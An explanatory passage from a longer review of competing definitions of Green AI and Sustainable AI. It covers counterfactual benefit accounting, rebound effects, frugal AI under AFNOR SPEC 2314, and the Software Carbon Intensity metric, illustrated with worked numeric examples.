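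A year later, the IEA put the potential energy savings at 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, again only if barriers fall. In its survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. In the same update, the IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The two percentages may not have exactly the same base, but they are close enough that the added demand could cancel the savings.

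Public claims that AI helps the climate usually have less support than the IEA provides. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) collected the most prominent of these claims and checked what each one cited. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on weaker sources such as company websites.

Joshi wrote the report for campaigners against fossil fuels, and both its title and its language are combative. The counts are still useful, because anyone can check whether a claim has a citation. They don't show that the uncited claims are false, and readers can learn little from a collection of prominent claims about the research literature, where the evidence may be better.

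Joshi also found that most of the claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, narrow tools that do one job such as classifying images, whereas most of the growth in electricity use comes from generative systems such as chatbots. He found no example of a consumer generative system that had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

The IEA's examples fit this pattern, since controlling ventilation or spotting methane leaks doesn't require a chatbot. Comparing the 1,400 million tonnes of savings with data-centre emissions therefore credits one kind of AI with the savings of another. Society could get most of the savings on the IEA's list without most of the growth in data centres. General-purpose models may still help the climate by speeding up the discovery of better materials or cheaper clean energy, but the IEA's total excludes such breakthroughs, and nobody can yet reliably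 estimate their effect.

The academic literature is far more optimistic than either source. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 82% of the 523 environmental studies in their review presented AI's impact as positive, and only 8% as negative. The result depends heavily on what a study looked at:

| What the study looks at | Share that are positive |
|---|---|
| A particular application | 92% |
| The computing itself | 69% |
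| Wider effects on behaviour and the economy | 53% |

Studies of applications make up 58% of the total, and many examine tools designed to help the environment, so most of them would be expected to look helpful. Only 11% of studies examine wider effects, where a rebound or a change in habits would show up. The 82% therefore reflects researchers' choice of questions more than whether AI is good for the environment.

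### Why a benefit needs a counterfactual

A footprint is an account of something that happened. The team can read the electricity off a meter, look up the grid's carbon intensity and add a share of the hardware. To calculate a benefit, it also has to know what would have happened without the AI, which is called the counterfactual:

Net emissions = footprint of the AI − (emissions without the AI − emissions with it)

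Nobody can put a meter on "emissions without the AI". Someone has to estimate them, usually the person who wants the credit.

Suppose the invented training run produced a program that controls the heating and cooling of an office building. Heating and cooling previously used 50,000 kWh a year on a grid at 400 g of CO2e per kWh, which emitted 20,000 kg of CO2e a year. The program saves 10%, or 2,000 kg a year. The run's footprint, including its share of hardware manufacture, was 520 kg at site P and 100 kg at site Q. The example ignores the electricity the program uses in operation.

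| What the owner would have done without the AI | Saving due to the AI | Net emissions, first year, run at P | Net emissions, first year, run at Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old controls | 2,000 kg | −1,480 kg | −1,900 kg |
| Bought a cheap timer that saves 8% | 400 kg | +120 kg | −300 kg |
| Bought an ordinary controller that saves 10% | 0 kg | +520 kg | +100 kg |

The AI and its footprint are the same in every row. The verdict changes because of a guess about what the owner would have done without the AI. In the middle row, the program comes out ahead at site P in its second year only if the owner would still have been using the timer.

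Footprint comparisons also need a baseline, since a claim that a model uses half the energy of its predecessor depends on which predecessor the team picked. But anyone can check that claim by running both models on the same chip. A program's effect on an office's energy use is harder to check because the office now runs with the program, though a careful study could compare it with similar buildings or switch the program off in alternate weeks.

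A benefit also depends on things unrelated to the AI, such as how clean the local electricity is. The same program would save 250 kg a year instead of 2,000 if it ran a building on a grid at 50 g per kWh. A developer can therefore make its program look eight times as beneficial by selling it to offices with dirtier electricity. Selling it there makes sense for the climate, but researchers can't use the larger saving to judge whether the program is well made.

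Several parties may also claim the same saving. The owner, the software company and the cloud provider could each report the 2,000 kg, and their reports would add up to 6,000 kg. Companies can double-count footprints too, but the reporting scopes make that overlap visible.

What would have happened without an AI tool is easy to test when the tool reduces AI's own footprint, which Clemm and Wimalawarne call "AI4greenAI". Suppose a scheduling program uses 20 kWh and cuts the energy use of an AI run from 1,000 kWh to 900. The total is 920 kWh, and the team can confirm the saving by running a smaller job with and without the scheduler. The narrow and wide definitions agree about this program because the energy it uses and the energy it saves are both part of the AI system's footprint.

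### Conditions for counting a benefit

Two proposals would count environmental benefits under certain conditions. In *Challenging AI for Sustainability* (2023), Falk and van Wynsberghe searched two databases and found about 6,700 publications after removing duplicates and some formats. They wanted to sort the publications into the two branches of Sustainable AI but gave up, because authors used "sustainability" too loosely to tell which branch each publication belonged to.

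One proposal would reserve the label "AI for Sustainability" for systems that provide information, lead to an action that serves an environmental goal, and come with an analysis of their own sustainability. A system that only predicts would get the lesser label "AI towards Sustainability".

They cite the German floods of July 2021 to show why prediction isn't enough. The floods killed 184 people in two states. Officials knew of the danger, but about a third of the people who answered a later survey had received no warning. By contrast, one farming system uses cameras and weather data to decide how much to spray, and acts on the decision within milliseconds. It cut fungicide use by 30% in European field trials and saved 61% on average when spraying weeds in Brazil.

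The action condition rules out many empty claims, but it can also exclude useful systems. A wind forecast that leads a grid operator to shut down a gas plant could save more carbon than any sprayer, yet it would get the lesser label unless the operator's decision counted as part of the system. The third condition requires developers to examine and reduce the system's footprint, not to show that the benefit is larger. Falk and van Wynsberghe think that nobody can yet calculate the net effect. They decline for now to call any system AI for Sustainability, because few developers analyse their systems' sustainability at all.

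Rojahn and Grum, who count benefits that fall within the same declared boundary as the costs, also list a non-AI alternative among the valid things to compare a system with. In the office example, this would force the developer to consider the timer. The comparison suits a program with one job in one building, but it suits a general-purpose assistant much less well, because the developer can't know what millions of users would have done without it.

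Their formal definition is looser than their explanation of it. It requires an AI system to maximise its "positive environmental impacts", and its examples are improved labour, faster work, better products and lower production costs. None of these is an environmental benefit. Lower production costs can easily harm the environment if they lead a company to produce more of something polluting.

### Applications that do harm

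In *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) argue that van Wynsberghe's two branches leave out a third group, which they call AI against sustainability. It covers every application of AI that harms the environment, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

They sort impacts by source. First-order impacts come from the AI system's hardware and electricity use, second-order impacts from what people use it for, and third-order impacts from the changes in prices, habits and economic structure that follow. They note that first-order impacts are almost bound to be harmful, since every AI system uses energy that would not be used without it. Second- and third-order impacts can be helpful or harmful.

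Their main examples are oil and gas exploration, deep-sea mining and targeted advertising. They cite an industry analysis suggesting that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%. Cheaper production can raise demand and delay the move away from fossil fuels. They also cite a study that found the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022.

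Kunkel and colleagues offer a classification and an argument, but no new measurements. The cost and investment figures cover digital tools in general, not AI alone. Estimating the harm, like estimating a benefit, would also require a comparison with what would have happened without AI. If AI makes one oil field cheaper to run, some of its oil will replace oil from elsewhere, and only the extra consumption adds to emissions. Their argument is convincing as an objection to one-sided accounts, but it does not show how large the harm is.

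The wide definition of 2023 counts AI that reduces human impact but does not subtract the added impact of AI that increases it. The IEA's savings include finding methane leaks at oil and gas sites and running fossil-fuel power plants more efficiently. An oil company could use AI both to stop its leaks and to pump more oil, and counting only the stopped leaks would make its use of AI look entirely beneficial.

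The narrow definitions have the same problem, because an efficient oil-finding model can satisfy them. Its developers would also satisfy the 2023 definition if they tried to reduce the model's own footprint. A reader who wants to know whether a system is good for the planet needs a figure for its footprint and a separate assessment of what people do with it, with the assumptions stated.

Kunkel and colleagues propose three remedies:

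- **Regulation:** companies would report the emissions caused by the use of their products as well as by their suppliers, and the EU's AI Act would cover environmental harm from applications.
- **Voluntary commitments:** professional bodies would include applications in their existing codes, since single companies can do little alone.
- **Dialogue:** researchers, companies, governments and civil society would discuss these effects in forums that already exist.

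The reporting rule could have the largest effect, because a supplier of AI to oil companies would have to show the result in its own accounts. It would also be the hardest to apply, because a firm that sells access to a general model, unlike one that builds exploration software, often doesn't know exactly what its customers do with it.

### What happened to inclusion

In the original proposal, Schwartz and colleagues wanted to reduce environmental harm and also to let researchers with little money compete. Some later definitions kept this social aim. Rojahn and Grum quote a 2023 paper in which Martínez-Fernández and colleagues define Green AI as building models that are "environmentally friendly and inclusive". Bolón-Canedo and colleagues write that Green AI ensures "any researcher with a laptop" can do high-quality research without expensive cloud servers.

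"Ensures" is too strong. A method that needs less computation lowers the cost of entry, but it can't stop the leading models from becoming even less accessible.

Other researchers dropped inclusion as an aim. Clemm and Wimalawarne restrict "green" to environmental effects. The 2024 definition by Cruz and colleagues mentions only environmental sustainability, although Martínez-Fernández, a co-author, had listed inclusion as an aim a year earlier. Rojahn and Grum note that cheaper research would let more institutions take part, but they treat this as a consequence of Green AI, not a requirement.

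Dropping inclusiveness from the definition of Green AI matters little as long as the definition still rewards using less computation, which both reduces environmental impact and lets more people take part in research. It matters more if the definition is based on carbon emissions, because an enormous model trained on clean power can meet that definition.

Some authors now want Green AI to cover far more than access. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* includes equity and governance, citing three works on how generative AI can improve accessibility, on digital innovation in the green economy, and on the links between carbon emissions, public debt and environmental policy. These works are about what technology or policy can do for society, so they don't show that equity is part of what makes an AI system itself green. The review's experiment measures the carbon emissions of six image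 models but no social effects.

Van Wynsberghe has continued to count the social harms of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability* (Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe, 2025) lists discrimination from biased data, surveillance and the targeting of voters alongside carbon emissions as ways in which AI is unsustainable. Saving energy does nothing about the social harms. A face-recognition system that tracks protesters could run on a small, efficient chip, and a more efficient one would be cheaper to put on every street.

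"Sustainable AI" is a better name than "Green AI" for the wider programme. If a single label covered both environmental and social effects, a company could point to its low energy use when critics asked about surveillance, or to its fair hiring software when they asked about its water use.

Some social harms come from the same supply chain as the environmental ones, and treating the two separately can hide the social harms. Mining pollutes the water of some communities, and workers in poorer countries label training data for low pay and with little job security. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that only 1% of 768 studies of AI and human well-being looked at harms from making and running computing hardware. Life cycle assessments follow the same supply chains but report impacts in kilograms and litres, so neither kind of research provides much information about the people who work in those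 supply chains or live beside them.

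## 2023–2026: Efficiency, total use and the question of need

An AI service can use less energy per task and still use more energy in total. Suppose a chat service answers 1 million questions a day at 1 Wh each, using 1,000 kWh a day. A year later, its engineers have cut the energy per answer to 0.1 Wh, but people ask 15 million questions a day, so the service uses 1,500 kWh a day. Under a definition of Green AI that counts energy per task, the service is ten times better than before, even though it uses 50% more electricity.

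Wright and colleagues raised this worry about efficiency in 2023. The dispute since then has been over how often it happens, whether efficiency causes it, and whether a definition of Green AI should address it.

### Rebound and Jevons' paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because they made coal power cheaper and so worth using for more things. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that expecting the opposite was "wholly a confusion of ideas".

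Economists call the general phenomenon the rebound effect, and measure it as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. If extra use cancels more than the whole saving, the result is Jevons' paradox, also known as backfire. In the chat service, the engineers expected to save 900 kWh a day:

| Questions a day after the improvement | Energy a day | Share of the expected saving lost |
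|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 kWh | 0% |
| 2 million | 200 kWh | 11% |
| 5 million | 500 kWh | 44% |
| 10 million | 1,000 kWh | 100% |
| 15 million | 1,500 kWh | 156% |

Rebound can therefore still leave a large saving, and only the last row shows Jevons' paradox. Economists still disagree about how common the paradox is. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) notes that some authors deny the effect, especially in its strongest form, and claims only that it is "at least a reasonable hypothesis".

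The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of an answer falls in proportion to its energy and the elasticity, ε, stays constant, then

Total energy ∝ (energy per answer)^(1 − ε)

As answers get more efficient, total energy falls if the elasticity ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If a tenfold fall in price leads to fifteen times as many questions, the elasticity is about 1.18. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists both elastic demand and an improvement in efficiency as conditions for direct rebound.

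But electricity is only part of the cost of an answer. If it accounts for a tenth of the cost, cutting electricity use tenfold lowers the cost by only 9%, and at the same elasticity people would ask about 12% more questions, not fifteen times as many. A chip that draws less power should therefore cause little direct rebound. A smaller model that answers sooner saves both electricity and chip time, so it lowers the price much more and could cause far more rebound.

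The examples so far are of direct rebound, in which people use more of the thing that became more efficient. In indirect rebound, they spend the money or time they saved on something else that uses resources. For example, a company that saves money on AI translation might spend it on flights. Economy-wide rebound happens when a cheaper technology speeds up growth or creates new industries, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

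### Evidence for rebound in AI

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, applied these categories to AI. They argue that counting only direct emissions misrepresents AI's effect on the climate and that better engineering alone can't be relied on to reduce that effect.

Their evidence for direct rebound is that efficiency and total use have risen together. AI chips have become more efficient, yet NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023. Data centres' average PUE has fallen, yet their energy use has risen. For indirect rebound, they point to speakers, fridges and phones that now come with AI features. Only the most recent iPhones could run Apple Intelligence at launch, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked.

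Some of the effects they describe are beneficial. Their example of an economy-wide effect is the long-term contracts that AI companies sign to buy renewable power. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed almost 30% of all such corporate contracts in 2020, which made building wind and solar farms less risky. Their examples of saved time are mixed. Google's data suggest that its AI-assisted navigation cuts a journey's emissions by 3.4% on average, while early research suggests that automating housework and office work raises resource use overall.

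These facts show growth alongside efficiency but don't establish that efficiency caused it. People might have bought the extra million GPUs anyway, because chatbots had become useful and investors were willing to pay for them. Luccioni and colleagues describe a rise in total use as "highly plausible" and accept that Jevons' paradox explains less when a technology is spreading through many industries at once.

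The chat service shows how much the missing fact matters. Suppose its users would have asked 12 million questions a day even at the old 1 Wh per question, because the product was new and good. Those questions would have used 12,000 kWh a day without the improvement and 1,200 kWh with it, an expected saving of 10,800 kWh. The service uses 1,500 kWh because the lower price attracted another 3 million questions, so the extra use cancelled 300 kWh, or 3%, of the expected saving. The meter readings for the two years are the same as in the last row of the table, where the rebound was 156%.

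Research on AI has seldom tried to tell such cases apart. *Expert Assessment* calls rebound one of the "most empirically supported mechanisms" by which AI could harm the environment. But Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that few environmental studies of AI look at such wider effects, and the support comes largely from other fields. Luccioni and colleagues cite work on energy, water, farming and roads, where widening a road has brought more traffic. This work makes rebound in AI likely but does not show how large it would be.

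The history of data centres is a reason for caution about predictions of runaway electricity use. Luccioni and colleagues describe a reply by the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who recalled similar predictions during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s. Those predictions failed, partly because they ignored how much more efficient data centres would become. Luccioni and colleagues agree that efficiency was largely enough to contain the impact in the past, but think generative AI is growing too fast for that to continue.

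In early 2025 they cited an IEA forecast that data centres' electricity demand would more than double by 2026. The agency now expects the doubling around 2030.

### How fast use is growing

The best recent figures cover prices, capacity, electricity and emissions. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives the fall as about 47% a quarter since 2023.

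However, a provider can lower its prices without using less energy if its chips become cheaper, a competitor forces it to, or its investors cover a loss. How fast prices fall also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

Capacity has also grown quickly. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do if they all ran AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. That capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power can now do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each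 quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Measure | Change in a year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold fall | Energy, and how much people use |
| Energy of the median Gemini prompt (2024–25) | 33-fold fall | Number of prompts, and the heaviest ones |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold rise | How busy the chips are, and their energy |
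| Computing power of AI chips | 2.6-fold rise | The same |
| Electricity for all data centres (projected, 2025–30) | 14–16% rise | How much of it is for AI |

The last row is derived from the IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and its projections of 950 to 1,000 for 2030. Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly than AI's computing power, partly because data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing and partly because newer chips do more work per kWh. Efficiency is therefore slowing the growth in total use but not stopping it.

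Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. For example, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Luke Emberson, tracks use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay. These researchers have unusually strong reasons to use agents heavily and unusually little reason to worry about the bill, so their use is a poor guide to everyone else's.

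A chip shortage would change how rebound works. If customers are queuing for chip time, any hour that a more efficient model frees goes to the next customer, and the data centre draws about as much power as before. At least until the queue cleared, software improvements would produce more answers but save almost no energy, and total electricity use would depend mainly on how many chips companies install.

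Many users of chat services pay nothing per question, so they never see a lower price when computing gets cheaper. Providers may respond to their lower costs by offering longer answers or letting the model reason for longer. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* predicts that even a further 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. Using up those gains would require 10,000 times as much computation. At the current growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, that would take about six years, so the prediction isn't absurd, but it assumes that this pace will last.

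Emissions reports show what happens at the level of whole companies. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, compared each company's latest total with the starting year of its climate pledge:

| Company | Latest total, million tonnes CO2e | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.3 (2025) | +58% since 2020 |
| Google | 14.5 (2025) | +81% since 2019 |
| Amazon | 80.9 (2025) | +58% since 2019 |
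| Meta | 8.2 (2024) | +60% since 2020 |

All four companies name data centres or AI as a cause, but their totals also include other sources, such as Amazon's deliveries, and several of the companies changed their accounting methods during the period. Amazon is the clearest example of a rate falling while the total rises. Its emissions per dollar of sales fell 38% while its total emissions rose 58%, which implies that its sales grew about two and a half times. Higher sales explain the rise in emissions at least as well as greater efficiency does. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts Google's 33-fold saving per prompt with the company's warning that building AI into more products may make its emissions harder to reduce.

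### Whether engineers should answer for the total

Defenders of an efficiency definition can accept all these figures and still keep it, because the same services would use far more energy without the gains. The chat service would need 15,000 kWh a day instead of 1,500 to answer its 15 million questions, so undoing the gains would not help the climate.

They can add that extra use is often the benefit people wanted. Masley's blog post *Jevons' Paradox* observes that many discussions of AI treat the paradox as a bad thing. More people getting medical information or translation is a good outcome, though it uses electricity. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) sets out the economic version of this view, in which cheaper AI spreads through the economy and raises productivity and welfare, but it proposes taxing the tokens that AI systems process. The tax could start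 only when AI is transforming economic growth, or when firms' profits pass a threshold, so that cheap AI can spread first. It is meant to address unemployment and inequality, but it would also restrain use.

On this argument, energy and climate policy should deal with total demand. A cap on power-station emissions would stop AI from raising them however much people used it, because any extra electricity would have to come from clean sources or from savings elsewhere. The cap would cover electricity for chatbots and aluminium smelters alike, and wouldn't require anyone to define Green AI. Luccioni and colleagues also report that policies that make resources more expensive have helped to control some rebound effects.

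The case for a narrow definition was that a team can test what it is responsible for. This is convincing for an engineer who shrinks a model, because the engineer can't control how many people use it. It is much less convincing for the company that sells the model, because companies routinely influence demand. A search company that puts an AI answer above every set of results chooses to generate millions of answers that nobody asked for, and a provider decides how long its model reasons by default. It would be reasonable to judge the model by its energy per task and the company's service by its total energy use per year. The policy argument works only where governments have capped or priced emissions.

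A related reply is that nobody singles out television or lighting, so there is no reason to single out AI. Luccioni and colleagues answer that society can and probably should judge some uses of AI necessary and others unnecessary, which extends the argument from how much energy AI uses to what it is used for.

### Frugal AI

The French approach called frugal AI begins with that judgement. Its main text is AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale* (AFNOR SPEC 2314). The ecology ministry asked AFNOR, France's national standards body, to coordinate the work, and more than a hundred contributors took part between January and June 2024. The document is an agreement among them and doesn't have the status of a French standard.

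The document treats efficiency and frugality as different things:

| | Efficiency | Frugality |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach a set result with the fewest resources | Accept a result that is good enough, and rethink the need |
| What takes priority | The need | The limit on resources |
| How it counts | Per unit of use | In total |
| Effects it covers | The system's own footprint | Also the effects of using the system |

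An efficient system therefore has to perform well enough while using the best known ways to save resources. A frugal service has to pass three tests:

1. Someone has demonstrated that the service needs AI, and that a solution using fewer resources wouldn't meet the same goal.
2. The producer, the supplier and the customer have adopted good practices to reduce its impact.
3. Its uses aim to stay within planetary boundaries, and people questioned the need for them beforehand.

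Suppose a town council receives 200,000 questions a year from residents, three-quarters of them about when the bins are collected. AFNOR gives a formula for a system's yearly footprint:

Footprint = a·x + b + c·y

Here a, b and c are the resources used: a for each answer, b for training and other fixed needs, and c for each retraining. The number of answers is x, and the number of retrainings is y. The figures below are invented and count only electricity. A large general model, which the council would use without further training, takes 2 Wh per answer. A small model takes 0.2 Wh per answer, but needs 100 kWh for initial training on council documents and 20 kWh for each update. Looking up a bin day or an ordinary web page takes 0.01 Wh.

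| Option | Calculation | kWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | 400 | 400 |
| Small model for everything, updated four times a year | 40 + 100 + 80 | 220 |
| Address lookup for bin days, small model for the rest, updated once | 1.5 + 10 + 100 + 20 | about 132 |
| Address lookup and ordinary web pages, no AI | 2 | 2 |

An efficiency test only compares ways of doing the job the council described, which was to answer residents' questions with an assistant. If the small model's answers are as good as the large one's, the test favours the small model, which saves 45% of the energy. But if the assistant proves popular and the council puts it on every page of its website, 2 million questions a year would use 580 kWh, more than the large model used at the start.

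The test of necessity starts from the last row. The council would have to show that web pages aren't enough, for instance because many residents can't read the local language well and need to ask in their own. If it can show that, the third option passes, but the second doesn't, because looking up a bin day doesn't require a language model. If it can't, the frugal choice is to use no AI, a conclusion that no efficiency definition could reach.

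The test of good practice is easy to apply. AFNOR's list of 31 practices includes reusing models trained by others and setting criteria for when to retrain. In this example, the small model's four updates use twice as much electricity as all its answers, so retraining matters more than energy per answer.

The planetary test is much harder to apply. At 400 g of CO2e per kWh, the third option emits about 53 kg a year, or 6% of the yearly climate budget per person implied by Falk and colleagues' figures. AFNOR's text doesn't specify whether 6% of one person's budget is a fair share for a town's questions. It also states that an assessment can compare two systems but can't be absolute, although a planetary boundary is an absolute limit. The test is a statement of intent, because the text says only that uses should "aim" to stay within the boundaries.

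For a service this small, the analysis might take more effort than the saving justifies. The tests make more sense for a national government considering the same assistant for 60 million people, or a company about to add one to every product it sells.

AFNOR's treatment of rebound is also incomplete. AFNOR defines direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound, and gives the example of driverless cars, which might lead people to travel further, replace their cars sooner and live further from work. It suggests that suppliers limit these effects through their business model, and that companies retire an existing application of similar impact whenever they launch a new one. But it admits that its list of good practices doesn't take rebound into account. A service could therefore follow every practice on the list and still multiply its total footprint as it grew.

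The practices also come from experience and votes, without measurements of what each one saves. The 83 participants came from 60 organisations, including 47 private ones, 22 of which were AI suppliers. They rated each practice for its benefit and difficulty. Their favourite was to consider alternatives to AI before choosing a solution, which is surprising from a group with so many AI suppliers. None of the five practices they rated easiest questions the need for AI. Those five include ordinary efficiency measures such as compressing data and reusing trained models.

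### Who may judge need

AFNOR's text requires a demonstration of need but doesn't specify who should assess it. It explicitly takes no position on the usefulness of services in fields such as health and security. A company that wants to call its service frugal must publish figures for its environmental impact, the good practices it adopted, and the harmful side effects it expects, along with any countermeasures. It doesn't have to publish its demonstration that AI was necessary, though it could include this among its good practices.

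In practice, organisations judge their own need for AI. The *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI*, a follow-up from Ecolab, the ministry's innovation laboratory, asks them to question that need "above all", and lets each one adapt the list of practices for its own charter. A hospital can do this well because it knows its work and pays for what it buys. A company that sells AI has an interest in finding that its customers need it. The short definition in *Guide IA Frugale*, performance that meets the need at lower cost, makes this easier because a seller can define the need broadly and then meet it efficiently. The guide lists the three tests straight after the definition, but a company could quote the definition without them.

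The obvious alternative is a public authority, as van Wynsberghe proposed in 2021 for training runs. But people disagree about which uses matter. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that, if energy were limited, society might favour AI that serves the UN's development goals or national security over AI that personalises advertising. Someone worried about surveillance might put national security last, and an advertising company could say that its advertisements pay for services millions of people use free of charge. An official who ranked these uses would be settling political questions as if they were environmental ones, and would have to do it again for every new use.

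Nobody can say whether a general-purpose assistant as a whole is necessary, because the same model may draft a cancer patient's questions for her doctor and write a thousand spam emails. A supplier could show at most that some uses are necessary.

Public purchasing avoids most of these objections, and AFNOR wrote the text partly for public buyers. A council deciding about its own AI assistant is spending its own money on a defined task and answers to voters for the choice, without having to decide what anyone else needs.

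For everyone else, a price on carbon or electricity would limit total use without officials deciding which uses deserve energy, since each user would decide whether a use was worth its cost. But a price favours users who can pay more. An advertising network could easily outbid a village clinic for the same chip time, and a government that objected would have to judge need itself.

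## 2024–2026: Definitions that require measurement, targets and disclosure

A team can meet most of the definitions covered so far without publishing any figures. Clemm and Wimalawarne's definition depends on what a method aims to do, and the 2020 wording by Schwartz and colleagues depends on whether researchers took cost into account. Since 2024, some definitions have required a green claim to include a measurement, a stated method and, in the strictest version, a target. Governments and standards bodies have begun to ask for some of the same figures, usually without using the term Green AI.

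### The Green Software Foundation's definition

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, writes standards for measuring and reducing software emissions. Its Green AI Committee agreed on a definition in 2024, which appears in the foundation's *Green AI Position Paper*. It says Green AI "focuses on reducing the environmental impact of AI systems throughout their lifecycle". The definition also emphasises standard measurement and metrics, which the committee expects to bring transparency, confidence in AI and continual improvement.

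Confidence in AI is an odd aim for an environmental definition, since good measurements might give people reason to be less confident. The committee's membership may explain this aim. Its chairs came from Accenture and Microsoft, and most of the other ten members worked for companies that sell or buy AI, including IBM's Red Hat, Siemens, HSBC and UBS. Only one member, Federica Sarro of University College London, is listed with a university. Members from these companies know which figures a business can collect, but they also have a stake in the results.

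The committee divides the lifecycle into six stages: preparation, data engineering, training, integration, operation and end of life. During preparation, developers should ask whether they need AI at all. AFNOR SPEC 2314 begins with the same question, but the foundation's committee doesn't ask developers to demonstrate the answer. The committee also counts the production and disposal of hardware among AI's impacts, but a company that follows the six stages could easily overlook both. None of the stages covers mining or chip manufacture, and end of life means decommissioning an AI system, which may leave its servers free to run another one.

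The committee excludes the use of AI for sustainability, Responsible AI (fairness, transparency and other effects on people) and AI safety. It argues that many groups already promote AI for sustainability, that few work on AI's own footprint, and that covering both would draw attention away from the footprint. Verdecchia and colleagues had chosen the opposite scope a year earlier.

The definition doesn't specify how large a reduction has to be or what to compare it with. It also doesn't make clear whether Green AI includes a company that publishes careful figures for a model with an enormous footprint but doesn't reduce it, or a student who halves a model's energy use on a laptop, perhaps without a standard metric. The definition therefore works better as a statement of what the foundation's members intend to work on than as a test. For a test, they would have to use the foundation's metric.

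### Software Carbon Intensity

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, adopted that metric as an international standard in March 2024. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* defines it as a rate:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R

- **E** is the electricity, in kWh, used by the hardware the software runs on. It includes machines that the team has reserved but left idle, and should include the data centre's cooling and other overheads.
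- **I** is the carbon intensity of the local grid.
- **M** is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware.
- **R** is the functional unit, such as one user, one request or one training run.

The specification divides up hardware emissions by time, as Wu and colleagues did, and also by how much of the hardware the team reserves:

M = TE × (TiR ÷ EL) × (RR ÷ ToR)

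TE is the hardware's total embodied emissions, TiR the time reserved, EL the expected lifespan, RR the resources reserved and ToR the total resources. In the specification's example, making a device causes 1,000 kg of emissions and the device lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. Reserving all of it for an hour adds about 28 g, and reserving a quarter of its processors for an hour would add about 7 g.

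With one run as the functional unit, the formula gives the same totals for the invented training run as the earlier life-cycle account, 520 kg of CO2e at site P and 100 kg at site Q. The specification adds rules about what a team may include in the sum.

Under the strictest rule, only a real cut in emissions lowers the score, so carbon offsets, renewable energy certificates and contracts to buy clean power don't count. If the company at site P bought enough wind-power certificates to cover all 1,200 kWh, its score would still be 520 kg. Google is one of the foundation's steering members, but the carbon figure it published for a Gemini prompt is market-based and would nearly triple under this rule. The rule stops companies from improving their scores through such purchases, but it also gives them no credit for a long-term contract that gets a new wind farm built.

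The specification gives teams much more freedom in how they calculate the grid's intensity. A team may use the average for all the power on the grid, or the marginal intensity, which covers only the power stations that respond to extra demand. The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose that site Q's grid averages 50 g per kWh because most of its power is hydroelectric, but a gas plant at 450 g supplies any additional electricity. With the marginal figure, the run at Q scores 1,200 × 0.45 + 40, or 580 kg, which is worse than P's 520 kg on the average figure. Both methods are valid, and the team must disclose which it used, but a reader who sees only the two scores could draw the wrong conclusion.

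SCI is also a rate rather than a total, so it can't detect rebound. The chat service in the earlier example would have improved its score while using more electricity.

### Separate scores for building and using a model

The Green Software Foundation's version for AI keeps the formula and adds rules about boundaries and units. The foundation's steering committee ratified the specification in late 2025 and planned to submit it to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the timeline in *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

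The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes the main change, which is that a provider should publish two scores. The provider score covers developing, training and deploying the model, while the consumer score covers inference and monitoring. Each score is meant for the people who can reduce the emissions it covers.

Keeping the scores separate avoids having to divide the training emissions among the model's answers. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* explains why this division is difficult. The amount to divide depends on whether it includes experiments and failed runs. Requests also differ in size. Classifying a single token and holding a 4,000-token conversation each count as one request, although the conversation takes at least ten times as much computation. The invented run's 520 kg comes to 0.52 g per answer if the model gives a million answers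 and 0.052 g if it gives 10 million, and when training ends the team can't know how many it will give. However, separate scores let a company advertise whichever looks better.

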